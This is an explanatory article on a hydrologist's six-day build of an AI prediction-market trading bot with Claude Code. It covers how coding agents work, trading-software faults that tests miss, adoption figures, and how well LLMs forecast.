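# The hydrologist who built an AI trading platform in six days with Claude Code

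## The article, its author and what he reported

In spring 2026 Bloomberg published *I built an AI trading platform in 6 days. That's terrifying*, an opinion piece by Darri Eythorsson, a computational hydrologist at the University of Calgary who studies rivers, snowmelt and glaciers. Eythorsson reported that he had built an autonomous trading platform in under a week, though he had never traded anything. He used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes, runs and corrects software on a user's computer from plain-language instructions. The platform is a trading bot, a program that decides on and places trades without a person approving each one. It works on prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen.

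How easy this was frightened him. He reasoned that thousands of other people could do the same, and that nearly all their bots would rely on the same few large language models (LLMs), which are AI models, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that are trained on text and can read, reason and write. Bots that used the same model might therefore all go wrong at the same time.

### Event contracts, Polymarket and Kalshi

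His bot trades event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose that in late May an exchange lists a contract on whether Calgary's airport will record more than 100 millimetres of rain in June. The lowest asking price is 41 cents and the highest bid is 38. The 3-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint, about 40 cents, implies a probability of roughly 40%.

A trader who expects a wet June buys a "yes" contract for 41 cents. In the simplest case, someone else pays 59 cents for "no", and the two payments make up the dollar that one of them will collect. Neither can lose more than the price paid. If storms arrive in mid-June and bidders start offering 70 cents, the trader can sell for a gain of 29 cents. Otherwise the contract settles after 30 June, when each "yes" is worth either $1 or nothing, based on the weather service's rainfall record, as set out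 in the contract's rules. The trader then makes 59 cents or loses 41, before fees.

A bot trades on the gap between its own estimate and the price. If it estimates a 50% chance of a wet June and that estimate is correct, buying at 41 cents earns 9 cents on average. If the true chance is 35%, the same purchase loses 6 cents on average, however carefully the bot made its estimate.

Two exchanges dominate the business, according to *The Last Human Trade*, a commentary for investors. One is Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Its customers verify their identities and hold ordinary dollars, and Kalshi settles each contract using the source named in the contract's rules. It won the right to list political contracts after fighting the CFTC in court.

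Polymarket was built on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. On its international exchange, traders pay from a digital wallet with a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. To settle a market there, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and others have a short time to dispute it. If the dispute persists, holders of a separate crypto token vote on the answer. Polymarket barred US customers in 2022 after a settlement with the CFTC, and returned to the US in late 2025 through a licensed exchange it had bought.

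These differences matter to anyone who connects one bot to both exchanges. Two contracts that seem to cover the same event can settle differently if their wording or judges differ, so a price gap between the exchanges doesn't guarantee a profit. Outsiders can also rank Polymarket's wallets by profit and guess which ones are bots, because its ledger is open, while Kalshi's customer accounts are private.

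### What he says he built

Eythorsson describes the platform in two short paragraphs. He writes that it connects to three exchanges and collects news from RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a website's new articles), web searches, Reddit and Twitter. An LLM analyses each market, estimates the probability of the event and decides when the price is wrong. The Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet, then sets the size of the position. Other parts of the program manage risk across open positions and choose the exchange for each order. In the rain example, such a bot would find a forecast of a wet June, estimate the chance at 50%, compare that with the price of 41 cents, calculate a stake and send the order, at any hour and unsupervised.

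He counts about 50 modules and calls the system "production-grade". A module is usually one file or a small group of files with one job, so the count is a better guide to the program's breadth than to its size. He described what he wanted, Claude Code wrote it, and he reviewed the result and asked for changes. He puts the cost of entry at a laptop and a monthly subscription. He estimates that five years earlier the same system would have been the main asset of a funded start-up with a team of eight, but he gives no basis for the comparison.

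Eythorsson describes two separate uses of AI. Claude Code wrote the program, and an LLM inside the finished program makes forecasts repeatedly for as long as the bot runs. He does not say which LLM this is, although his whole argument is about forecasters.

That argument starts from the claim that the barrier to automated trading has collapsed. High-frequency trading required physicists with doctorates and computers housed next to the exchange's, and quantitative hedge funds required millions in capital, whereas Eythorsson needed a subscription. He infers that thousands of people are building similar bots, nearly all on Claude or GPT, and that these bots will interpret the same news in the same way. For example, if a country such as Turkey, Brazil or South Africa published an ambiguous budget revision, the bots would all mark down its credit at once, sell within minutes, and cause a funding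 crisis that the budget alone would not have caused. He acknowledges that central banks and financial regulators have warned about shared models, but says they monitor banks, while a private person with a bot reports to nobody. He therefore wants AI companies to disclose how much people use their models for autonomous trading, exchanges to pause trading when bots on the same models move together, regulators to register every trading bot regardless of size, and small open economies to build up reserves. He expects trading in prediction markets to be almost entirely between machines within a year, and the same to be true of most liquid markets within three years.

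His figures come from other sources. He cites a survey of 906 developers by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, in which 71% of those who regularly use coding agents used Claude Code. He also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code writes 4% of public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and repeats reports that bots hold 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts and that AI agents run more than 30% of its wallets. These figures make it plausible that Claude Code is popular and that bots are common, but they don't show which models make the bots' forecasts, and the argument depends on that.

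### When it appeared, and where

Bloomberg published the article in April 2026, but the exact day is uncertain. Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, carried Eythorsson's full text through the Tribune Content Agency at 4:21 a.m. on 29 April. Advisor Perspectives reprinted it the same day as *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying*, crediting Bloomberg News. The article cannot be older than April because Eythorsson cites an assessment that a Bank of England committee made that month. He says only that he built the platform "a few weeks" before the article, which points to March or early April.

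A third version needs more care. Griffin (2026), *AI lets anyone build a Bloomberg style trading platform in hours*, repeats nearly the same text under another name, without crediting Eythorsson, and changes the six days to one. A few lines later, however, the job still takes "less than a week", and the narrator, now a professional futurist, still counts himself among the hydrologists. The page is dated 1 April, but nothing else supports that date. If it is right, the article quoted an April assessment on the first day of that month.

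One change in that copy affects the meaning. Eythorsson writes that algorithms account for 70% to 80% of spot currency trading, while Griffin writes that roughly 70% is executed electronically, which is a weaker claim because people can also trade electronically. It is unclear whether Griffin corrected the sentence or copied a later Bloomberg version.

Syndication brought the article to local readers in Ohio and to financial advisers, but no readership figure has been found, so there is no good evidence that it was widely read. No published reply has been found either, nor any later statement by Eythorsson about the platform. His traceable public work after April is all in hydrology.

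### "No relevant background"

Eythorsson writes that he has shown what one person with "no relevant background" can do. There is no reason to doubt that he lacked a background in finance, but he did have one in software. The only hint of this in the reprints was the word "computational" in his job title.

He finished his doctorate in Arctic environmental science in 2023 and went on to Calgary, where CIROH, a US research institute for water forecasting, listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in 2025. There he leads SYMFLUENCE, an open-source framework for hydrological modelling formerly called CONFLUENCE. According to SYMFLUENCE's *Changelog* (2026), the code moved from his personal GitHub account to the project's own when the name changed. *On the Architecture of Integration in Hydrological Modelling* (Eythorsson, 2026) presents the framework and lists him first among 25 authors.

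A hydrological model uses weather data to compute how much water a river will carry. A researcher who wants to compare several models has to fetch weather records in different formats, convert them for each model, run the model, adjust its settings until the simulated flow resembles the measured flow, and score the result. SYMFLUENCE does all of this from a single configuration file. At a workshop on 28 May 2026, Eythorsson, Montoya and colleagues (2026) reported in *Orchestrating Reproducible, Scalable, and Transparent NextGen and NextGen-Adjacent Workflows* that SYMFLUENCE had 27 models in six programming languages, more than 60 data handlers, 17 methods of adjusting the settings and at least 99 test files, and had gone through 24 releases. It is designed mainly to convert each data source once into a common format that every model can read. With 27 models and 60 sources, this takes 87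 adapters (27 + 60), compared with 1,620 (27 × 60) if every pair had its own.

A trading platform poses much the same engineering problem. News and prices arrive in different formats that a forecasting model must be able to read, and each exchange requires orders in its own format. Eythorsson does not claim to have reused the design, and nobody can check without the code. But someone who has already split a large program into interchangeable parts knows what to ask a coding agent for, and has a fair chance of noticing when the code it writes is badly organised.

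He had also worked with LLMs before. In 2025 he co-wrote *Toward Automated Scientific Discovery in Hydrology*, a commentary in the journal *Hydrological Processes* that introduced INDRA, a prototype in which several specialised LLMs help a researcher conceive, set up, run and interpret a river model. *AI enhanced environmental modelling workflows* (Eythorsson, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2025) describes separate LLM agents for hydrology, hydrogeology, meteorology, data science and geospatial analysis. The agents exchange views in a structured dialogue, and the system records every modelling decision and the reasons for it.

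SYMFLUENCE also had its own LLM agent. Its release notes list commands for the agent in version 0.7.0, dated 10 February 2026, some weeks before the trading platform. According to SYMFLUENCE's *AI Agent Guide* that June, a user could ask in plain language for a new watershed project or a calibration run, and the agent would carry out the steps. It could also propose changes to the framework's code, which a person had to review before they were added. By July the developers had replaced this agent with a command that hands the work to an outside coding agent, and SYMFLUENCE now looks for Claude Code first. That change came after the article, so it does not show that Eythorsson was already using Claude Code for hydrology when he built the bot.

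His case is therefore evidence of what a scientist with experience in modular software and LLM agents, but none in trading, can build in six days. We can't infer from it how a newcomer to programming would have done. The INDRA commentary stresses that people must keep oversight of such systems, yet about a year later he was running one for trading that worked around the clock unsupervised. He does not mention this contrast.

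### What the article leaves out

Eythorsson published no code with the article, and no public repository for the platform has turned up since. In March 2026, before the article came out, SYMFLUENCE's GitHub page showed 11 repositories, and the six it featured were all for Earth science. His account is therefore the only source for the 50 modules, the risk controls and the order routing, and nobody outside appears to have inspected or tested them.

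Eythorsson also does not say how much capital he put in or what return he got. The only sums in the piece, $10,000 and $10 million, belong to a hypothetical comparison between a small bot and a large one. He does not explicitly say that the bot trades with real money, although "it trades prediction markets" suggests it does. He calls the system "competitive" and writes of "my edge", but gives no figures for either. Traders use "edge" to mean the amount by which the true probability exceeds the full cost of the contract. The bot had been running for a few weeks at most when he wrote, so even a full account of its trades would have been short.

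He also leaves out two smaller details that bear on his thesis. He names Polymarket and Kalshi but not the third exchange. If it is a stock or currency market, his platform has already made the move beyond prediction markets that he expects such bots to make later. He also never identifies the model that makes the forecasts, so readers can only assume that his own bot is an example of the shared dependence he warns about.

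The most telling omission is that Eythorsson does not report whether his bot's probabilities came closer to the outcomes than the market prices did. He insists on this kind of benchmark in his own field. At the workshop in May, he and colleagues had participants fit a standard model to the Logan River in Utah, with 200 rounds of adjustment. The fitted model scored 0.595 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a forecast that simply repeated the river's usual flow for each month scored 0.700. The exercise taught participants that a model can get a respectable score with no skill at all, and that only a comparison with a simple alternative reveals this. In a prediction market, the price is that alternative, and a bot that cannot beat it pays the spread and the fees for no return.

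## How a coding agent can write such a platform in six days

Eythorsson reports building fifty modules in six days, or eight or nine a day. Few programmers could write that much by hand, but with a coding agent the person types very little, so the pace is plausible. He may not have had time to check the code thoroughly, though, and a trading program can pass all its tests and still lose money because of a bug.

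### The working loop of Claude Code

Claude Code is an LLM with ordinary software around it. The LLM on its own can only produce text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, changing a line, running a command or searching the web, and feeds the result back so the LLM can choose the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, acting and verifying, which repeat until the task is complete.

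Take a connector that fetches prices from an exchange for the rain contract described earlier. Building it might go like this:

1. The user types an instruction: fetch the best bid and the lowest asking price for every open weather contract, return them in the format the other connectors use, and try again if the exchange does not answer.
2. Claude Code reads the existing connectors to find that format, and looks up the exchange's documentation. It also loads a file called CLAUDE.md, where the user keeps standing instructions for the project.
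3. It proposes a plan: which files to create, how often to request prices, what to return when nobody is bidding. In "plan" mode it leaves the source files alone, so the user can correct the design before any code exists.
4. It writes the connector and some tests. A test is a short program that runs the connector on a known input and compares the output with the expected answer. Before changing an existing file, Claude Code saves a copy so that the user can undo the edit.
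5. It runs the tests. Suppose one fails because the exchange sends prices as text and the connector tries to subtract them as numbers.
6. It reads the error message, which gives the file and the line.
7. It adds a conversion from text to number on that line and runs the tests again, and keeps going until they all pass.
8. The user reads the code, or compares a few prices with the exchange's website, and then accepts the work or types a correction that starts another round.

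The last step is easy to skip. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives a similar example, in which Claude adds a "like" button and tests its own work before the user checks it by hand.

Steps 2 to 7 need no typing from the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the weeks when Eythorsson built his platform. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response. In each round, Claude took around ten actions on average and wrote some 2,400 words. If a small module takes one or two such sessions, one person can finish eight modules in a long day. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, which fits Eythorsson's account of describing, reviewing and redirecting.

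Claude Code can restore a file, but it cannot reverse what it has done on someone else's computer. This is dangerous for a trading program because if a test sends a real order to an exchange, going back to the old code does not cancel the order. Users can guard against this by requiring approval before each command, or by letting an automatic classifier block the risky ones. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

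An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost when this happens. A rule against sending real orders during tests therefore belongs in the CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session, rather than in an early message.

### Why trading software suits a coding agent

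Exchanges want programs to connect to them, so they document which address to contact, which fields to send and what format the reply takes. Programmers have also published many open-source connectors and trading bots, and many of these are probably in the training data of an LLM trained on public code. The code is also quick to test, because a request for a price returns an answer in about a second and anyone can compare it with the price on the exchange's website.

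The work also divides easily into separate parts. A connector doesn't depend on how the bot makes forecasts, and the part that calculates stakes needs only a probability, a price and an account balance. Claude Code can therefore build and test each part without reading the whole program. This helps when the LLM can only process a limited amount of text at once and the user has little patience for reviewing code.

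All this makes it easy to get a program that runs. But the quick tests check whether the software handles data as its writer expected, and expensive mistakes in trading often come from the writer expecting the wrong thing.

### Faults that passing tests do not reveal

When Claude Code writes both a connector and its tests, the same misreading of the documentation can end up in both. Suppose an exchange lists only bids, and the best ones for the rain contract are 38 cents for "yes" and 59 cents for "no". The asking price of "yes" is then 41 cents, which is a dollar minus the 59-cent bid for "no". A connector that uses 59 cents as the asking price of "yes" is wrong by 18 cents, but it will pass any test that checks for 59.

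Settlement rules are another source of mistakes. Calgary is six hours behind UTC in June, so a storm at 7 p.m. on 30 June is dated 1 July in UTC. If the contract is based on local dates and the bot uses UTC, the bot will leave that storm out of the June total. The arithmetic is correct and the code runs without an error, so only someone who has read the contract's rules and knows how the weather service keeps its records would notice.

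Duplicate orders come from unreliable connections. The bot sends an order to buy 100 contracts, the exchange accepts it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The bot treats the order as failed, sends it again, and ends up with 200 contracts. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to each order so that the exchange can reject the repeat. A test against a simulated exchange that always answers will not reveal that the bot omits this number.

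Leaking a key is a security fault that doesn't affect how the program runs. An exchange identifies a bot by a secret key, and anyone who has the key may be able to trade from the account. A beginner can easily leave a key in the source code and then publish the code. Claude Code adds a less obvious risk because it saves every message and result of a session as plain text on the user's computer, including any key the user pastes into the conversation.

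A faulty backtest can go unnoticed the longest. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. The result is worthless if the program has access to information that nobody had at the time. For example, a bot will seem very accurate if it "predicts" June rainfall on 10 June using a monthly summary published in July. So will a forecasting LLM that learned the outcome in training. Neither error crashes the program, and the high simulated profit gives the builder a reason not to look further.

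### A build that took months

*Building a Production-Grade Trading System with Claude Code*, an account by the blogger hoiboy-uk, shows how such faults surface in a larger project. The builder had studied trading for about three years before writing any code, and had worked for eight years at the software company Canonical. The first version was a spreadsheet connected to a stockbroker. In October 2025 the builder moved to Claude Code, and over the next five months recorded 9,437 commits (saved sets of changes to the code), or about 69 for each of the 136 days worked. By the builder's count, 51.5% of the commits were fixes.

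In March 2026 the builder found negative holdings of Apple shares in the account. A negative holding is a short position, a bet that the price will fall, and the system was never supposed to take one. The tests had caused this by placing sell orders for Apple, their default share, when they finished. The orders stayed open and accumulated, and when they went through there were no shares to sell. No money was lost because this was paper trading, which uses simulated money at real market prices.

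The builder then went through all 174 end-to-end tests of the system. At least 25 of the checks inside them could not fail, such as a check that a number was zero or more. The passing tests had also missed other faults. One part of the system had dropped half of its market-sentiment data for 45 days without reporting an error. Another had written blanks into every entry of the order log since it went into use. The program also kept five separate records of its holdings, and a profit-taking order and a loss-limiting order on the same shares could both go through at once. The fix routed every order through a single gateway and kept one authoritative record of positions.

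This system seems to be bigger than Eythorsson's, with eight strategies covering 592 shares, its own backtesting engine and a dashboard, so the months it took don't directly show how long his platform needed. The account is also as unverified as his, because the code is private. But hoiboy-uk's report of the faults is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the builder. The system was still trading only simulated money when the builder called it "production-grade", the same term Eythorsson uses for his.

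Other solo builders, such as Jake Nesler and hoiboy-uk, knew more about trading than Eythorsson did when they began. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) opens with Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer in Pennsylvania who had traded options around his day job before he built a bot based on his own trading habits. With less trading knowledge than either of them, Eythorsson was less likely to recognise an order that should never have existed.

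### What "production-grade" would require

The term has no fixed definition. For a bot that trades real money unattended, a sensible minimum is that it restarts after a crash without losing track of its open orders, and regularly compares its own record of positions with the exchange's. If the two differ, it should stop and alert its owner. It should keep its keys out of the code and log enough to reconstruct every trade. Its tests have to fail when the code is broken, which someone can check by breaking it on purpose.

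Claude Code could write all of this in six days, but that is too little time to see how the platform performs in operation. A contract on June's rainfall takes a month to settle, so Eythorsson could not have followed even one from purchase to payment during the build. Exchange outages, disputed settlements and changes to an exchange's interface are even less frequent. The sentiment fault in hoiboy-uk's system lasted more than seven times as long as Eythorsson's build. Eythorsson ran the bot for a few more weeks before he published, but he reports nothing about errors or repairs from that period.

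His use of the term is still in line with how many developers describe their own work. In Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today*, a software vendor's survey, 77.1% of respondents said they went from a working AI-generated prototype to production-ready code in days or less, though each decided what "production-ready" meant. At companies with more than 5,000 employees, 18.5% said it took months, compared with 5.5% elsewhere, perhaps because more people have to approve a change at large companies.

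Man Group, a regulated investment firm, works to a more demanding standard. According to Anthropic's *Building signals that trade themselves* (2026), the firm trades real capital on signals that AI researched, backtested and proposed. Around 750 developers and analysts there share more than 100 written procedures that explain the firm's methods to Claude Code, under rules designed to satisfy its compliance staff. Eythorsson used much the same AI, but Man Group already had people who could recognize a bad signal.

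### How well coding agents do, and for whom

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions is the best evidence here on how well people without programming jobs do with coding agents. Claude rated each user's command of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert and judged whether the session had achieved its aim. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work that matched the request. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job.

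| Outcome of the session | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. But when a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for all other users.

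These results support part of Eythorsson's claim. A hydrologist can get working code out of Claude Code about as often as a professional programmer can, and he had built modular software before. But Anthropic's scale measures how well someone knows the particular task, so the same person could count as an expert when asking for another data connector and as a novice when deciding how to handle an order that the exchange has only partly filled. He was a beginner on the trading part of the platform, and beginners had about half the rate of verified success.

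The study has weaknesses. Anthropic was studying its own product, and Claude rated both the user's skill and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have raised both ratings. Nobody checked whether the code kept working afterwards. A platform also takes dozens of sessions to build, and a mistake in an early one can spoil later work.

Experts have achieved far more than Eythorsson in the same time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reports that the developer Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language in six days. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, estimated that a human team would need about a year. Lichtenberg advises caution about this example because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. A rewrite can also be checked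 against a working original, while a new trading bot has none. Sumner also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Eythorsson's best option in March was probably Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, according to Nesbitt's *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026).

The tools improved during the months Anthropic studied. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions, according to a company filing cited in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026). Someone who repeated Eythorsson's experiment in December would find it easier.

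Programmers usually propose a change to a public project as a "pull request", which the project's owners then merge or reject. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (Amplifying, 2026) puts the merge rate for recent Claude Code requests at 91.1%. That rate is limited evidence of quality, because many changes are merged without independent review. In a sample of 268 merged requests from various agents, a human other than the author had reviewed only 44%, even though the sample was limited to projects that belonged to organisations or had some following. Fewer than half of Claude Code's merged requests (47.5%) changed a test file. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with coding agents were bigger than those by humans alone, which leaves more for a reviewer to read.

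Merge rates are an even worse measure of security, since an owner can merge a change without noticing that it exposes a key. In an on-stage interview reported by Lichtenberg, Cherny said that once Claude was writing the code at Anthropic, review became the bottleneck, followed by maintenance and security. The company now has several instances of Claude review each change before a human approves it, and it regularly scans for vulnerabilities. Cherny said that the reviewers catch "pretty much every bug". A person working alone can set up something similar, as hoiboy-uk has done with three Claude models that check each change in turn. But the builder has to think to ask for these checks, and Eythorsson mentions only his own review.

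### The two adoption figures

The first of Eythorsson's two figures for Claude Code's popularity is that 71% of regular users of coding agents use it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) supports the substance of this claim, ranking Claude Code first in a survey with more than 900 responses. The respondents were subscribers to an engineering newsletter who volunteered to answer, so they probably follow new tools more closely than most programmers do. In Stack Overflow's late-April survey, GitHub Copilot led with 65% and Claude Code had 50%. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that 71% is too high for developers in general.

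The second figure comes from O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026). *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, published on 5 February, says that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub and that, at its current rate of growth, it would pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Eythorsson repeats both numbers correctly, though the 4% figure was two months old by April.

Counts like this mostly rely on the co-author credit that Claude Code adds to its commits by default. Users can turn this credit off, so the counts miss some work. The credit also shows only that Claude Code took part, and a person may have written most of the change.

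By the end of November, the forecast looked close to right by one measure, as Amplifying found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of new public pull requests. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the share of GitHub pull requests that began with a draft by any coding agent rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September.

But the forecast was about commits, and the evidence on commits points to a lower share. Amplifying counted 3.8 million commits with Claude Code's mark in one week of late November. Rojas gives 2.5 billion public contributions for the year to September, or about 48 million a week, which would make Claude Code's share roughly 8%. This is only a rough check, since "contributions" may include more than commits, the weekly total has been growing, and Amplifying warns that its larger counts can swing by 30% to 40%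 between runs. GitHub's totals also differ between sources. Willison (2026) quotes its chief operating officer as saying that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025, whereas Rojas gives 12.9 billion for the year to that September. These must be counts of different things, and a percentage can change a great deal depending on which total is used.

The share is even smaller in software that many other programs depend on. In 5,682 such projects, Nesbitt found that commits declaring help from any AI tool rose from 0.48% of all commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Claude Code made up 57% of the tools named and accounted for much of the jump in early 2026. Its co-author credits rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, around the time Eythorsson was building his platform.

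His argument depends more on a large number of separate builders than on a large share of code, and the data support him on that point. In Amplifying's recent sample, Claude Code's pull requests averaged only 1.4 per author, compared with 9.7 for Devin, a rival agent, so a great many people are using it. The number building trading bots is unknown. About 6% of the agent-written work that Amplifying could classify was in finance, which also includes accounting tools and payment systems.

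## How the bot turns news into a probability

Eythorsson's code is private, so public bots of the same design are the best guide to how his bot probably makes forecasts. The closest match is datori's public Polymarket bot, *market-edge*, which searches for mispriced contracts, estimates probabilities with Claude and sizes its stakes with the Kelly criterion. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven LLMs on Polymarket contracts, and its code has separate modules for market data, news, LLM analysis and trading. The forecasting website Metaculus enters its own bots in its tournaments and prints their prompt in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Eythorsson's bot may differ from these bots in any detail.

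### From a list of markets to one number

The bot first has to choose which contracts to forecast, because good forecasts cost money. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, the top 15 prize winners in an autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. Cheng and colleagues' collection from one week in February 2026 included 26,784 open markets, so forecasting each one once would cost about $37,500 at that rate. Datori's bot therefore screens contracts with a cheap model, Claude Haiku, and uses the more expensive Claude Sonnet only on the promising ones.

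Suppose the Calgary rain contract passes the screen. The bot downloads the contract's rules along with the prices. Cheng and colleagues instruct the LLM to follow these rules over its general knowledge, because a contract can depend on a detail that its title leaves out. The rules might say whether hail counts as rain, or what happens if the gauge fails for two days. Some Polymarket contracts have a clause that splits the dollar equally between "yes" and "no".

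Next, Datori's bot searches the web for news and compiles a dossier. Cheng and colleagues collected articles from Google News and found some for 91.6% of their markets. A useful dossier on the rain contract would include the seasonal outlook, the latest ten-day forecast and the rainfall so far. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which a bot's error score was 3.6 times as high without search. The choice of search service seems to matter much less. Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same LLM but different search set-ups, and the differences in their scores could have been due to chance.

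The LLM then receives a prompt with the question, the rules, the date and the news. In its prompt, Metaculus asks the LLM to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome before giving a probability. Metaculus also reminds the LLM that the world usually changes slowly.

Datori splits this step into several passes. In the first, Claude estimates a base rate (how often such events have happened in the past) without seeing the market price. If June rainfall had exceeded 100 millimetres in 12 of the past 30 years, the base rate would be 40%. In the second pass, Claude revises the figure using the dossier. An outlook for a wet June might raise it to 55%. In the third, Claude looks for reasons the estimate could be wrong, such as the poor record of month-ahead rain forecasts, and might lower it to 50%.

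An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so Metaculus's bots run the prompt five times and take the median. If the answers are 44%, 48%, 50%, 55% and 70%, the median is 50%, and the 70% outlier doesn't skew it. Combining different models can help more if they make different mistakes. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, nostreambot, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models, and includes Grok because its answers correlate less with the other models' answers. In the same tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

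Datori's optional last pass corrects the bot's calibration using its record on earlier questions. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies this by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose events the bot gave an 80% chance have happened only 70% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.61 and adding zero turns 80% into 70% and 90% into 79%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Choosing the constants well requires many settled forecasts, which Eythorsson's bot could hardly have had after a few weeks.

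The rain forecast therefore stays at 50%. The contract costs 41 cents, which leaves an apparent gap of 9 points, so the bot may buy it. Cheng and colleagues instead accept a trade only if the LLM's confidence in its chosen side is at least 60%. Their system would probably skip this contract even at 20 cents, although that price would be a bargain if the true chance were 50%.

### The Brier score

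The Brier score is the usual measure of how good such forecasts are. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Here is a small invented example that compares a bot with the market price.

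| Contract | Price | Bot | Outcome | Squared error of price | Squared error of bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet June in Calgary | 40% | 50% | No (0) | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| Minister resigns | 10% | 20% | No (0) | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Central bank cuts rates | 70% | 85% | Yes (1) | 0.0900 | 0.0225 |
| Rocket launches by Friday | 90% | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.0675** | **0.0881** |

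The bot did better on the rate cut and worse on the other three, so the market wins. Four questions are far too few to show which is the better forecaster. A single upset can decide the result, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a 95% forecast gets a penalty of 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a 60% forecast.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares LLMs with this kind of constant forecast on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. A trader needs to compare forecasts with the market price, which is harder to beat. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available stand-in for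 the true probabilities, which nobody can observe.

Datori made this comparison on past markets, where lower scores are better. The market price scored 0.0155, while Claude scored 0.0261 with the price and 0.0905 without it. Seeing the price made Claude much more accurate, but its adjustments made the forecast worse on average than the price alone.

### How well LLMs forecast in late 2026

Datori's bot is a single example that uses one company's models, and LLMs do better on larger benchmarks, at least when compared with people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probability forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half from databases, such as those of economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier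 score of 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5, and a better 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median forecast of the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

By July 2026 the best systems had caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to compare results on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to this old baseline in *Not So Fast*. Despite that commercial interest, the objection is fair, and the institute has planned a new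 round of human forecasts.

Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. Its spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. On 99 of these, a team of the ten best bots competed with ten "Pro" forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. To score a question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03, roughly the score they would get if the Pros gave the actual outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26 for the bots. Neither the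 spring nor the summer result shows which team was better. In summer, Pros took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in spring.

These tournaments support Eythorsson's claim that an outsider can now build a serious forecaster. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring. Some of the top ten in the autumn 2025 tournament took less than 40 hours to build, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. But the leading bots are specialised systems, which do better than a bot that simply asks a standard LLM. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that standard models were about six months behind the specialised ones.

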